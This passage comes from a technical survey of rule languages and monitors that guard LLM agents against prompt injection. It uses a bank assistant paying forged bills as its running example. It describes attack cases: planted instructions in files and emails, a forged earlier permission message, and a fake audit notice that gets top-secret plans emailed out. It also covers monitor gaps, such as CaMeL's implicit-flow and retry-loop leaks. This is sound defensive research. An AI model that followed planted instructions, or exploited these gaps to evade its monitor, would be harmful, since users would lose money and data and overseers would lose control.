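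SEAgent, from Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, also follows influence, but its labels belong to agents, tools and databases instead of individual pieces of data. A tool has five labels: what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trustworthy; and whether its output is personal. A rule describes a path between tools or agents:

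```
Goal deny
Path tool:read_file -> * -> tool:$B
Rule B.sensitivity == "HIGH"
```

This rule blocks any highly sensitive tool that data from `read_file` may have reached, even through other tools. The policy writer does not have to name `schedule_payment`, or any payment tool the bank adds later, as long as somebody labels them as highly sensitive. But SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so a new payment tool with the wrong label is unprotected. And because `read_file` has a single set of labels that cannot change while the system runs, the rule treats the customer's own notes the same as a stranger's bill.

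SEAgent tries more specific rules first, meaning those with fewer wildcards. A rule can also prompt the user for a decision. If the user chooses to always allow the pattern, SEAgent adds a specific rule that takes precedence, which can widen the policy as "always allow" buttons in products can.

### How richer rules go wrong

| Language | What a rule can test | A call that no rule covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
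| Progent | The current call's arguments | Blocked |
| Labels, in Garby and colleagues' bank | The source and permitted readers of each argument | Runs, if the tool has no test |
| Cedar | The current request and stored facts | Blocked |
| Dogwood | The same, plus earlier calls in the session | Blocked |
| Sapien | The order of calls, their arguments and earlier results | Blocked |
| FORGE | Anything recorded as a fact, including chains of influence | Depends on the deployment |
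| SEAgent | Paths between labelled tools and agents, and arguments | Allowed |

A more expressive language can reduce both over-permissive and over-restrictive errors. Tiffany and colleagues give an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, and the list requires a reply. A model that could only allow or forbid whole tools classified the email tool as too dangerous and withheld it, so the task failed. When the model could write Sapien rules, it allowed the agent to email only the sender of the list.

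A rule that depends on earlier actions gives its author more details to get wrong. InfoQ reports a warning from AWS about a rule that limits an agent's transfers to $5,000 in total. The rule can add up either requested or completed transfers, and the two versions differ by one word. If the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, a rule that counts completed transfers lets all three through, because the total is still zero when each request arrives, whereas counting requests would make the monitor block the third.

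Counting requests works in the first example but not in every rule. AWS gives another example, a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the previous one. This rule has to refer to completed transfers, because if it referred to requests, each new request would match itself and the agent could never transfer anything.

A wrong name can also make a policy fail. In one of Sapien's generated policies, the model got the name of an argument wrong, which left the real argument unrestricted. Ji and colleagues' paper prints a rule with a condition on a tool's "integrality", although the label is called "integrity". This is probably only a typo in the paper, since SEAgent blocked every attack in their benchmark tests. But if actions are allowed by default, the same mistake in a live rule could disable it without anyone noticing. Cedar avoids the problem by checking the names in a rule against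 a declared list of actions and attributes.

Detailed rules can also be too strict, because their author has to guess what the data will look like. One Sapien policy required the text "London Luxury Hotel", which came from the user's request, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury". A rule that allowed or forbade the booking tool as a whole would not have had this problem.

Expressive rules are also harder to check. Dogwood's conditions on history do not work with Cedar's automated analysis, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Policy writers who use these conditions therefore lose a way to find mistakes, even though such rules are more error-prone. Palumbo and colleagues say that Datalog policies can still be usefully checked, for example for contradictions, but that the checks may be incomplete when rules are recursive.

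It probably makes sense for the bank to write each part of its intended policy in the simplest language that can express it. A limit on one payment needs only a condition on an argument, and a stored list of past recipients can handle "paid before". A limit on the day's total needs a history of payments, and "named by the customer" needs some record of where the account number came from. Writing all of these rules in the most powerful language would make the simple ones prone to the same mistakes as the complicated ones.

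All of these languages work best with narrow tools. A rule can easily restrict the recipient of `send_money`, but a tool that runs any Python program is much harder to restrict because the monitor would have to determine what the program does. Tiffany and colleagues removed such a tool from one of their benchmarks instead of trying to write rules for it.

### Words that somebody has to define

Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an English rule that forbids sending a message outside the organisation if it is influenced by untrusted input and contains sensitive data. The rule translates neatly into Datalog, with one term each for "external", "tainted" and "secret". But the Datalog rule does not define which files are sensitive. FORGE receives that information from outside, and the policy relies on it but cannot check it. In one of their experiments, the files and recipients already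 had clearance levels, from unclassified to top secret, but few people's inboxes have such labels.

Other terms depend on a judgement about what the user's words mean. For a simulated airline, Palumbo and colleagues have a rule that denies a booking with checked bags unless the user asked for bags. The rule is precise, but somebody has to write code that reads the conversation and decides whether the user asked. A customer who says "I'm moving abroad for a year" has arguably not asked for bags, but might want them.

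Even experts can disagree about what counts as "trusted". Ji and colleagues had a model label the tools in a benchmark and then had people check the labels. Wikipedia was labelled unfiltered, meaning unverified, so SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks in which the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or make an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would unblock both tasks, but the same rule would then give less protection, because anyone can edit Wikipedia and an attacker could plant an instruction in an article.

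Some systems use a language model to answer such questions. A Sapien rule can ask a model whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and FORGE rules can call a classifier. Tiffany and colleagues limit the risk by asking the model one narrow question and giving it only the text needed to answer. A deceived model can still approve a bad summary, but it cannot change the recipient if another part of the rule fixes the recipient. However, the part of the policy that depends on the model's answer is no longer certain.

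Most of the remaining attacks seem to fall in this uncertain part. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's policies under harsh assumptions: the attacker controls the agent completely, and every question to a model gets the answer "yes". They classed 82% of the attacks that the policies still allowed on AgentDojo as semantic, meaning that no fixed test could separate the harmful action from a legitimate one. Most involved the content of a file, a message or the agent's final answer. A single attacker goal, which only requires the agent to output a certain sentence, made up 36% of the successful attacks, so the 82% partly reflects the benchmark's choice of goals. But the share was 84% on a second benchmark, for which the researchers wrote the goals themselves.

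### Bills that say whom to pay

As the banking example showed, a rule about where an account number came from cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one. A rule about the path the number took cannot either, because the account numbers on both bills have the same label and reach `send_money` through the same calls.

The same problem arises in smart homes. Ji and colleagues set up a smart home protected by CaMeL. The owner asks the agent to let in a daughter and says that her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access to the front door. Ji and colleagues do not say what label rule, if any, applied to the ID. A rule requiring a trusted ID would have stopped the attacker, but it would also have locked out the daughter.

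Three of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and act on it. One of them tells the agent to follow the file's instructions exactly. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with its policy checks switched off, the planning model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in the file. The program satisfied the request but gave control to whoever had written the file, which CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted data is meant to prevent.

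Garby and colleagues argue that these cases mark a limit of all defences that track the flow of data, because four independent systems were left with the same few failures. But they report that only their system and CaMeL failed on a payment directed by a document. CaMeL and two other systems share a failure involving hotel reviews, in which the agent quoted a review word for word and the benchmark's text search counted this as a successful attack. The argument from identical labels supports their claim better than the count of four systems does.

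Sapien can postpone writing part of a policy until the agent has fetched the data it depends on. If the request is "do the tasks on my to-do list", the initial policy allows the agent to fetch the list and leaves the rest unspecified. A model then reads the list and writes rules for the tasks it contains. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated the instructions to the list, as if its text had been part of the request. They add that an attacker who can edit the list doesn't need prompt injection, because they can just add a task.

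That defence is convincing for a list that only the user can edit, but weaker for a bill, because anybody can send one, and a customer who asks the agent to pay a bill has not agreed to pay whoever wrote it. In their own security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assume that every tool call is allowed once an attacker controls the text that fills such a hole.

The bank can reduce the damage with the rules it already has. The limit of 500 also applies to forged bills, and by comparing the recipient with past ones, the bank can catch a forged bill made to look like it came from a power company the customer has paid for years. But the bank can't use either rule to confirm that the first bill from a new landlord is genuine. For that, it needs information from outside the file, such as the customer confirming that the account number matches the one in the lease.

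## What a security proof promises when the policy is wrong

Some of these systems come with a mathematical proof that the monitor enforces its policy. The proof shows only that the agent follows the written rules, not that the rules are right, so it would not help the bank with a new landlord's first bill.

### The guarantee and its condition

As before, *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the written policy *P* allows, and *I* is the set that the intended policy allows. Let *E* be the set of calls that the agent carries out in one run. An enforcement proof establishes the first line below, but the bank and its customer want the second:

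```
E ⊆ A(P)    the written policy allows every executed call
E ⊆ I       the intended policy allows every executed call
```

The second line follows from the first if *A(P)* ⊆ *I*, meaning the policy has no over-permissive error. The proof takes *P* as given, so somebody has to show separately that this condition holds.

Suppose the bank's rule caps payments at 500 but doesn't restrict the recipient, and a forged bill makes the agent pay 500 to an attacker. The payment is in *A(P)*, so the theft is not a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem still limits the damage, because any unwanted call must be in *A(P)* but outside *I*. The attacker cannot take 501 in one payment or use a tool that the policy blocks. A mistake in the policy weakens this protection but does not make the theorem false. The theorem holds even if the policy allows every call, but then it provides no protection.

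The proof also holds when the policy is too restrictive. If *P* blocks every call, *E* is empty and the first line is trivially true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) points out that a monitor that denies everything meets the paper's definition of security, so developers have to check separately that the agent can finish its tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues likewise guarantee that an agent under FORGE adheres to its policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the Datalog rules or in the facts they rely on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the policy as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must be correct for the system to be secure.

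*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, proves that every system action a safeguard lets through is permitted and accurately recorded. The theorem does not cover what users or the outside world do, or the resulting state of the world. For example, a cap of 500 on each payment does not guarantee that the customer's balance stays above zero, because the agent may make several payments and the customer may also spend money.

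### Progent's guarantee starts from the first policy

Progent's guarantee takes a different form because its policy can change during a task. Shi and colleagues prove that, between approvals, each new policy allows only calls that the previous one allowed:

```
A(P0) ⊇ A(P1) ⊇ A(P2) ⊇ ...
```

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. An attacker who fools the model that updates the rules cannot add a tool or a recipient without approval, because a solver compares the new policy with the old one and would detect the addition. But if the first policy lets the agent pay anyone up to 500, the attacker's account is already in *A(P0)* and can stay in every later set. They assume that the user's request is benign and expect the model to write a narrow enough first policy from it. They acknowledge that an ambiguous request, or a user who wrongly approves an expansion, can undermine the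 guarantee.

Progent also has a setting that accepts every policy expansion without asking anybody, which Shi and colleagues used by default in their tests to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement still holds in this setting, because the software counts as the approver, but it no longer prevents an attacker from widening the policy.

Shi and colleagues describe a tension between automation and deterministic enforcement, and no setting in Progent offers flexibility, full autonomy and a meaningful formal guarantee at once. If Progent refuses all expansions of the policy, the agent may be unable to do tasks whose details emerge as it works. If it accepts all of them, the guarantee means little. If a person reviews them, the agent is less autonomous.

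Shi and colleagues guarantee that Progent's generic rules, which hold for every task, and its task-specific rules together allow only what the generic rules allow. Under their own procedure, this is true only if "allow" means "do not forbid". Progent checks the generic rules first and turns to the task-specific rules only if no generic rule decides the call, so the task-specific rules can allow a call that no generic rule covers.

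The same procedure can also bypass a good rule. If the bank writes its ceiling as a generic rule, "allow `send_money` if the amount is at most 500", Progent allows a payment of 450 without checking the task-specific rule that allows payments only to the landlord. The bank should instead write "forbid `send_money` if the amount is over 500", which leaves smaller payments to the task-specific rules.

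### Which mistakes people notice

A customer will complain if a rule blocks the rent payment. But if a rule is so permissive that it allows a theft, the monitor will not raise an alarm, and any log will record the theft as an ordinary permitted payment. The customer may eventually notice the missing money, but someone whose inbox an agent has forwarded may never find out.

A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people soon detect, while a mistake in one that excludes access tends to let somebody in and may go unnoticed. Jerome Saltzer described this asymmetry in an early MIT memo, *csr rfc 011*, and again with Michael Schroeder in a 1975 paper, in a passage that the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) quotes. Since the designers of a large system will inevitably overlook something, refusing by default is safer.

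This is a good argument for default deny, but default deny exposes only some mistakes:

| Mistake | Under default deny | Under default allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule for `schedule_payment` | The monitor blocks all scheduled payments | Scheduled payments to anyone go through |
| The rule for `send_money` omits the recipient | Payments to anyone go through | Payments to anyone go through |
| The rule for `send_money` is too strict | The monitor blocks legitimate payments | The monitor blocks legitimate payments |

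The default matters only in the first row. A bank that uses default deny will soon notice if its policy leaves out a tool, but may not notice if it leaves out a condition.

Some errors that make a policy too restrictive also go unnoticed. When Progent blocks a call, it sends the agent a standard message to try other tools or arguments. If the agent finds another way to do the task, the user may never learn that the call was blocked.

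An over-permissive policy can look too strict. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves each reply before her agent sends it, but the monitor checks only that she has approved an email, not what the email contains. A planted instruction makes the agent send her private data first. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's own reply. If she notices, she might well conclude that the policy is too strict.

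### Noninterference

For systems that label data, the central property is noninterference, which means that changing one kind of input cannot change another kind of output. Under noninterference, if two runs of the bank's assistant have the same customer and the same request and differ only in the text of a bill, any value the system labels as trusted is the same in both. So if the account number passed to `send_money` is labelled trusted, whoever wrote the bill cannot have influenced it. The same applies to secrets. If two runs differ only in the customer's balance, everything labelled public is the same in both.

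Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic version of this, because a language model's answers are partly random. It holds for every program in LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, including programs a model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proof with software called Lean.

The one exception in their theorem is that untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes, for example by making it fail a security check. Garby and colleagues limit how much this can reveal. If 10% of runs fail to finish with either bill, the probability of any trusted result can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two bills. If every run finishes, the probabilities are identical.

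The theorem guarantees that the interpreter tracks labels correctly as a program runs, but it does not determine which data should be labeled untrusted or which tools should check labels. The tool developer has to label each source correctly and include a check in every sensitive tool. In LLMbda, data without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer adds a tool for reading text messages and forgets to label its output, an account number in a stranger's message counts as trusted. The theorem still holds in this case, because the interpreter correctly tracks the label it was given, even though that label is wrong.

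A missing check is just as harmful. In Garby and colleagues' prototype bank, the recipient of a scheduled payment can be correctly labeled untrusted, but no rule checks that label.

Garby and colleagues point out that if the labels and checks are right, even a fully compromised planning model could do only what the checks in the tools permit, as long as its program contains no endorsement.

### What endorsement gives away

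In LLMbda, endorsement is a program command that can remove the untrusted label from a value but not the label that marks the value as secret. If the program endorses an account number from a bill, the number passes the check in `send_money`. Garby and colleagues let the planning model write these commands before it reads any outside data.

They prove a second theorem for programs with endorsement, which guarantees that no amount of endorsement can turn a secret into public data. But the program loses its protection against tampering for every value it endorses, and nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing everything. In the bank example, the theorem would still protect the customer's secrets while the attacker collected the payment. Both of the successful attacks in Garby and colleagues' tests depended on an endorsement.

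Endorsement is hard to give up because Garby and colleagues' agent cannot pay a bill based on a file without it. They describe ways to restrict endorsement, such as endorsing only values from a small fixed set or preventing endorsed text from producing code that contains further endorsements, but somebody has to choose these restrictions. Each endorsement is in effect an exception to the bank's policy, and a model may write it without any administrator seeing it.

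The second theorem can also hold without guaranteeing any security. It has a setting for the part of a label that endorsement may change, and Garby and colleagues note that if a developer chooses the whole label, the security condition is vacuous.

### Enforcement faults in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found programs that could bypass a correct policy in CaMeL. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its designers call formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work.

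CaMeL can miss a leak when a program skips a step. In a simplified example, the policy forbids revealing a customer's balance. A program sets a variable to "yes", then changes it to "no" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. If the program then sends an email only when the variable is "yes", CaMeL doesn't block it, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. Researchers described this kind of leak in the 1970s.

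Another fault lies outside CaMeL's interpreter, in the ordinary loop that retries a program when it fails. This loop does not track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. Most systems that track information flow tolerate a single leak of this size, but the loop can repeat it. Twenty answers are enough to work out a balance of up to about a million. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the problem, but without a formal guarantee.

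An attacker would first have to get the planning model to write such a program, which is difficult when the model sees no outside text. But these faults break the first line of the guarantee, *E* ⊆ *A(P)*, and better rules would not fix them. A proof about the interpreter would rule them out, but it would not show that the bank had forgotten to restrict recipients.

### Using the plan as the policy

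Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Dongol describes an assistant that sends the user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting. Its replies depend on the user's calendar, so it violates noninterference even when it works as intended. The usual remedy is a policy that lists what the agent may release, but somebody has to write one for each task.

Dongol avoids this by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys planted instructions. The real agent is secure if injections don't let an attacker tell apart any secrets that the attacker couldn't tell apart with the reference agent. A planted instruction to send the calendar passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. An instruction to include a password reset code fails,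 because the reference agent would never reveal the code.

Nobody has to write a release policy, but the plan now has to be correct. If the plan sends the user's account number to everyone who emails the user, the reference agent does the same and the comparison detects no fault. The test also accepts some disclosures that the user did not authorise, such as sending the calendar to someone who never asked for a meeting. It covers only leaks, so an injection that makes the agent pay an attacker without revealing anything is out of scope.

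Dongol proves that one simple defence passes the test for every plan, under certain assumptions, including that each injection triggers a single call. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. If the monitor withdraws the email tool only after the agent has read an email and then a secret, an injection in the email can send the secret first. If the email tool is among those withdrawn, the agent cannot reply to an email it has read.

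As with labels, someone has to decide what counts as untrusted. Dongol notes that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source.

### Comparing a policy with its source text

None of these proofs compares the written policy with the intended one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a criterion, called mutual entailment, for formal policies that come from ordinary language. A formal policy meets it if, in every state that the deployed system can reach, the policy permits and forbids the same actions as the original text, such as the bank's one-sentence rule.

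No program can directly check whether the formal policy matches the sentence it is meant to express, because ordinary language is ambiguous. The position paper names three open problems: grounding, checkability and synthesis. Grounding means defining the terms in the text. For example, the bank has to decide whether an account number counts as "named by the customer" if it appears only in a file that the customer mentioned. Until the bank decides, the question of whether the policy matches the sentence has no definite answer.

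Checkability is how reliably a program can compare the text with the formal rules once the terms are defined. Any automatic comparison will sometimes be wrong, but it might become reliable enough if people wrote their instructions in a fixed format or used a restricted policy language. Even a small error rate per rule adds up over a whole policy. The test policy in *Tether* (2026), which presents another policy engine for agents, has 24 rules plus many lists and exemptions. If a translator had a 99% chance of getting each rule right, independently of the others, there would be a 21% chance that at least one of the 24 was wrong, and the monitor would enforce a wrong rule as strictly as the others.

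Synthesis is the translation of written instructions into a policy. A translator should come with a limit on how far its policy can differ from the text, even if exact agreement is impossible. It should also be able to refine the policy as the instructions change during a task. Existing systems typically have a language model translate the instructions and do not validate the result.

Solving all three problems would still not guarantee that *A(P)* equals *I*. If the bank's English sentence omits recipients, a perfect translation will omit them too. *Tether* offers a different check, which tries to prove that a policy can never lead to a state its user has described as bad, but the user has to think of that state first.

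### Cases that look the same to the monitor

The bank may know exactly what it wants and still be unable to enforce it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove a theorem about decisions in which a good case and a bad case look identical. They state it for agents, but the argument applies equally to a monitor.

Take a payment of 450 to the account number on a bill. In one case the new landlord sent the bill, so the payment is appropriate. In the other, an attacker forged it. The monitor sees the same thing in both cases, including the agent's history and the results of any checks. Let *p* be the probability that it allows the payment, given what it sees:

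```
probability of paying the forged bill      = p
probability of refusing the genuine bill   = 1 - p
sum of the two error probabilities         = 1
```

At least one of the errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. A monitor with fixed rules has *p* equal to 0 or 1, so it always gets one of the two cases wrong. Randomizing the decision only divides the errors between the cases.

How often this happens depends on what the monitor can observe. With labels, it can distinguish an account number the customer typed from the same number on a bill, but it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. If a trusted person checks the account number against the lease, the genuine and forged bills no longer look the same to the monitor, and the theorem does not apply.

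Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. They argue informally that pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless misleading contexts and each verification method covers only some of them.

Their experiment gives this argument only partial support. A model wrote emails to trick an email assistant into sending a message that the user had not authorised, and revised them after each failure. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, and with revisions it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Emails from an existing dataset, not tailored to the assistant, succeeded in under 1%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. An assistant with access to the user's sent mail could have looked for that message, so many of these attacks seem to have exploited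 a missing check rather than an unavoidable ambiguity.

The theorem also does not determine which error the bank should prefer. If paying a forged bill costs 500 and refusing a genuine one causes inconvenience worth 5, paying is cheaper if fewer than about 1% of such bills are forged. But attackers decide how many forged bills to send, and they will probably send more if they learn that the bank pays.

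## Attack tests of hand-written policies

Since a proof cannot show that a policy is right, researchers usually test policies by attacking agents that follow them. Attack success rates of zero are common for policies written by people. But a bad policy would often score just as well, so a rate of zero is often weak evidence that a policy is right.

### CaMeL with its policy on and off

One way to find out how much a policy contributes is to run the same agent without it. Garby and colleagues did this with CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated bank, using two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They ran each of the 16 user tasks three times, which gives 48 runs per model, and then repeated the tasks with each of the benchmark's nine attacks:

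| | Policy off | Policy on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

(Each attack figure would rest on 432 runs if all of them had finished. Many did not, and the table counts only those that did.)

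CaMeL resisted every attack with its policy on and 617 of 622 with it off. A policy with any number of mistakes would therefore probably have resisted between 99.2% and 100% of the attacks. If the bank's administrator forgot to restrict recipients, this test might not reveal the mistake.

CaMeL does so well without rules because planning before it reads outside data is normally enough to stop the attack in 97 of the 144 cases. Even in the other 47, where the rules should matter, only 3 of 282 runs without a policy ended in a successful attack. All three used MiMo-v2.5. For that model, Garby and colleagues estimate that CaMeL resists between 92.4% and 100% of such attacks with its policy, and between 88.9% and 99.6% without it. The ranges overlap so much that the test hardly shows whether the policy helps. (The other two attacks succeeded on the task of following a file's instructions exactly.)

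The policy's effect on task completion is much clearer. Across both models, completed runs fell from 66 to 36 out of 96. With only 16 different tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of more than 20 points, but the drop was large for both models. Garby and colleagues blame restrictions so strict that they make many tasks impossible.

Some of the refusals may have been correct. A careful bank, for example, might want its assistant to refuse any payment whose recipient comes from a file. AgentDojo counts every such refusal as a failure, so a drop in utility can come from over-restrictive errors, correct refusals, or both.

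### Tasks that need an exception

Garby and colleagues measured part of this loss directly by removing their own agent Randori's ability to endorse untrusted data. Without it, the number of runs Randori completed fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5.

Endorsement matters for the three tasks that require the agent to act on a file. Two of them are hard even with endorsement, so the drop would probably be larger for a better model.

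No attack succeeded against these two models, with or without endorsement. Randori failed twice, both times with GPT-5.2, when it made a payment by following instructions in a replaced file. The researchers did not rerun GPT-5.2 without endorsement, but they report that removing endorsement blocks the attack.

Randori completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5 even without endorsement, while CaMeL with its policy completed 18. Part of this difference may come from Randori's looser rules. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its rule for scheduled payments does not check the recipient, a gap that does not show up in the attack results.

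Utility also falls on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. TypeGuard, a system by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova that enforces similar rules in the programming language Haskell, completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, according to Garby and colleagues. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard also stopped all 105 attacks. Its designers observe that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". If they are right, even a perfect policy would block those tasks, and an agent could complete them only if somebody were allowed to make an exception.

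### Rules that already name the tools

Progent's best results come from rules that contain information an ordinary policy writer might not have. Shi and colleagues tested it on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, in which an attacker tries to make the agent call a harmful tool. With no defence, 70.3% of attacks succeeded. Hand-written rules reduced this to zero. Rules written by a model reduced it to 3.9%, and the remaining attacks succeeded mostly because the harmful tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

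Shi and colleagues think that people too would struggle to recognise the harmful tools unless they knew in advance which ones to trust. An August 2025 version of their paper also reports zero successful attacks on EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about health records. In both tests, the hand-written rules already name the trusted or dangerous tools. The results therefore confirm that the monitor enforces its rules, but not that a policy writer could work out which tools to name, which is the hard part.

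Shi and colleagues also found that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but their result depends on a similar assumption. They simulated a person who reviews the rules a model proposes and removes bad ones, and they assumed that this reviewer rejects any rule that would add a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients. A real bank customer sees only an account number, and has to work out whether it belongs to their landlord or to an attacker.

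In the main AgentDojo experiments on Progent, the researchers' only hand-written rules allowed common read-only tools in every task. They left the rest to a model. Allowing these tools is convenient because an agent has to look things up before it can act, but the researchers warn in the August 2025 version of the paper that read-only tools can also be high-risk. A tool that opens private messages cannot send them anywhere, but the agent may repeat what it has read in a later tool call or in an answer, and Progent does not check answers.

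*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses several such systems from outside, is less favorable to hand-written rules than the test results suggest. It describes writing the rules as error-prone and says Progent's guarantee depends heavily on their being correct and complete.

### Two policies under one monitor

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with an agent that could read classified files and send email. They wrote two policies. The first follows the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic set of rules for handling classified information. It lets the agent read only files at or below its own clearance and write only to people with at least that clearance. The second lets the agent read anything but blocks email to outsiders once the agent has read both untrusted text and a secret.

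In the attack, the agent has to summarise a document that contains a fake notice about a mandatory audit, with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. The researchers ran five trials of each version. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans every time. It never sent them with the Bell–LaPadula policy, at either of the two clearance levels tested, or with the other policy. The agent completed the harmless task in every trial.

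Five trials is very few, since an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail all five in about one experiment in twenty. More trials of the same kind would not have helped much, because the test used only one attack and one harmless task. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule as written, an agent with top-secret clearance cannot email even the canteen menu to a colleague with a lower clearance, because the rule depends on who receives the message and not on what it contains. The test could not expose this error because its one harmless task was an email to a colleague with a high enough clearance.

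Their larger experiment is more informative because the monitor stayed the same while the policy changed. They ran GPT-4o on all four parts of AgentDojo, with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, and repeated everything five times. One policy came from Fides, the label-based system by Costa and colleagues, and forbids any consequential action once the agent's conversation contains untrusted text. The other, their own, checks each action separately: whether the user asked for it, and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In the runs below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into AgentDojo:

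| Policy | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The policy from Fides | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues' policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two policies stop attacks about equally well, since the difference between their attack success rates, 0.6% and 0.9%, is within the variation between repetitions. But one lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks, so comparing attack success rates alone would not show which policy is better.

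Some of the attacks counted as successful had failed, because AgentDojo counts certain attacks as successes when the agent attempts a call, even if the monitor then blocks it. Without these, the success rates are 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining attacks concern the text of the agent's final answer, which the monitor did not check.

### Airline, car and hospital rules

Most tests of this kind have no written policy to compare with the rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of agents. Of these, 49 give the agent no rules, and 19 give only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven state rules precise enough to check, and the other five were unclear.

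The researchers considered reconstructing the missing rules from how benchmarks score their tasks, but found too many contradictions. In one benchmark about a sales database, one task requires the agent to refuse to say whether a potential customer qualifies, while another requires it to answer almost the same question, so no policy could satisfy both.

Hong and colleagues therefore picked two benchmarks with clear rules, τ²-Bench's airline assistant and CAR-bench's voice assistant for cars. They added MedAgentBench, whose agent works with hospital records, and had models write 88 rules for it, partly by analysing possible hazards. Then they judged which rules ordinary program code could enforce, and one of them coded the checks by hand:

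| Benchmark | Candidate rules | Rules about the agent's behaviour | Enforceable by code | Coded and tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 120 | 51 | 42 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 | 23 |

Code can enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules about behaviour. Of these, 88 need only a simple check, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The other five, all medical, need a rule about the order of calls or the flow of data. This should make such policies easier to write, although the evidence comes from narrow agents with few tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had precise rules that hold for every task.

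The other 33 rules need judgement. They cover the agent's tone, made-up facts, some procedures, and terms whose meaning depends on common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise enough for code to enforce, but it is over-restrictive, because a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation.

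In tests without the monitor's checks, the agent using GPT-5 broke at least one coded rule in 23% of ordinary medical tasks and in 62% of tasks where the user tried to manipulate it. With the checks, the reported rate is 0% in both cases. The researchers did not measure the 0% rate, but state that it holds "by construction" because the monitor rejects any call that breaks a coded rule.

The zero therefore applies to 23 of the 88 medical rules. Of the 11 enforceable rules left out, the benchmark already enforced one. The other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug, so an agent could order a drug in the wrong units and still count as 100% safe.

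The tests would not reveal errors in the 23 rules either. To count violations by the unprotected agent, Hong and colleagues ran the same checks in a mode that only recorded what they would have blocked. A check that misses a harmful order therefore misses it both with and without protection. A model wrote each hostile task to break one of the 23 coded rules, so no test looked for harmful actions that the rules fail to mention.

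More surprisingly, task completion rose in every comparison: from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o on the airline tasks, from 59% to 72% for GPT-5 in the car, and from 59% to 67% for GPT-5 on the medical tasks with the same set of tools. The airline gain could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. The researchers read the records of the runs and suspect that the error message helps, because when the monitor blocks a wrong action and explains why, the agent can try again instead of finishing with the wrong result.

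Palumbo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they translated the same airline's rules for FORGE. The average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though the rate for one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell slightly.

CaMeL's policy halved utility while these policies raised it, probably because they forbid different things. These policies block actions like cancelling a flight that has already left, which is wrong whatever the agent was trying to do, so blocking it doesn't reduce utility. CaMeL's policy restricts actions by the labels on their data, so it can block paying a bill because the account number came from a file, even though the user often wants that bill paid.

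### What a rate of zero can show

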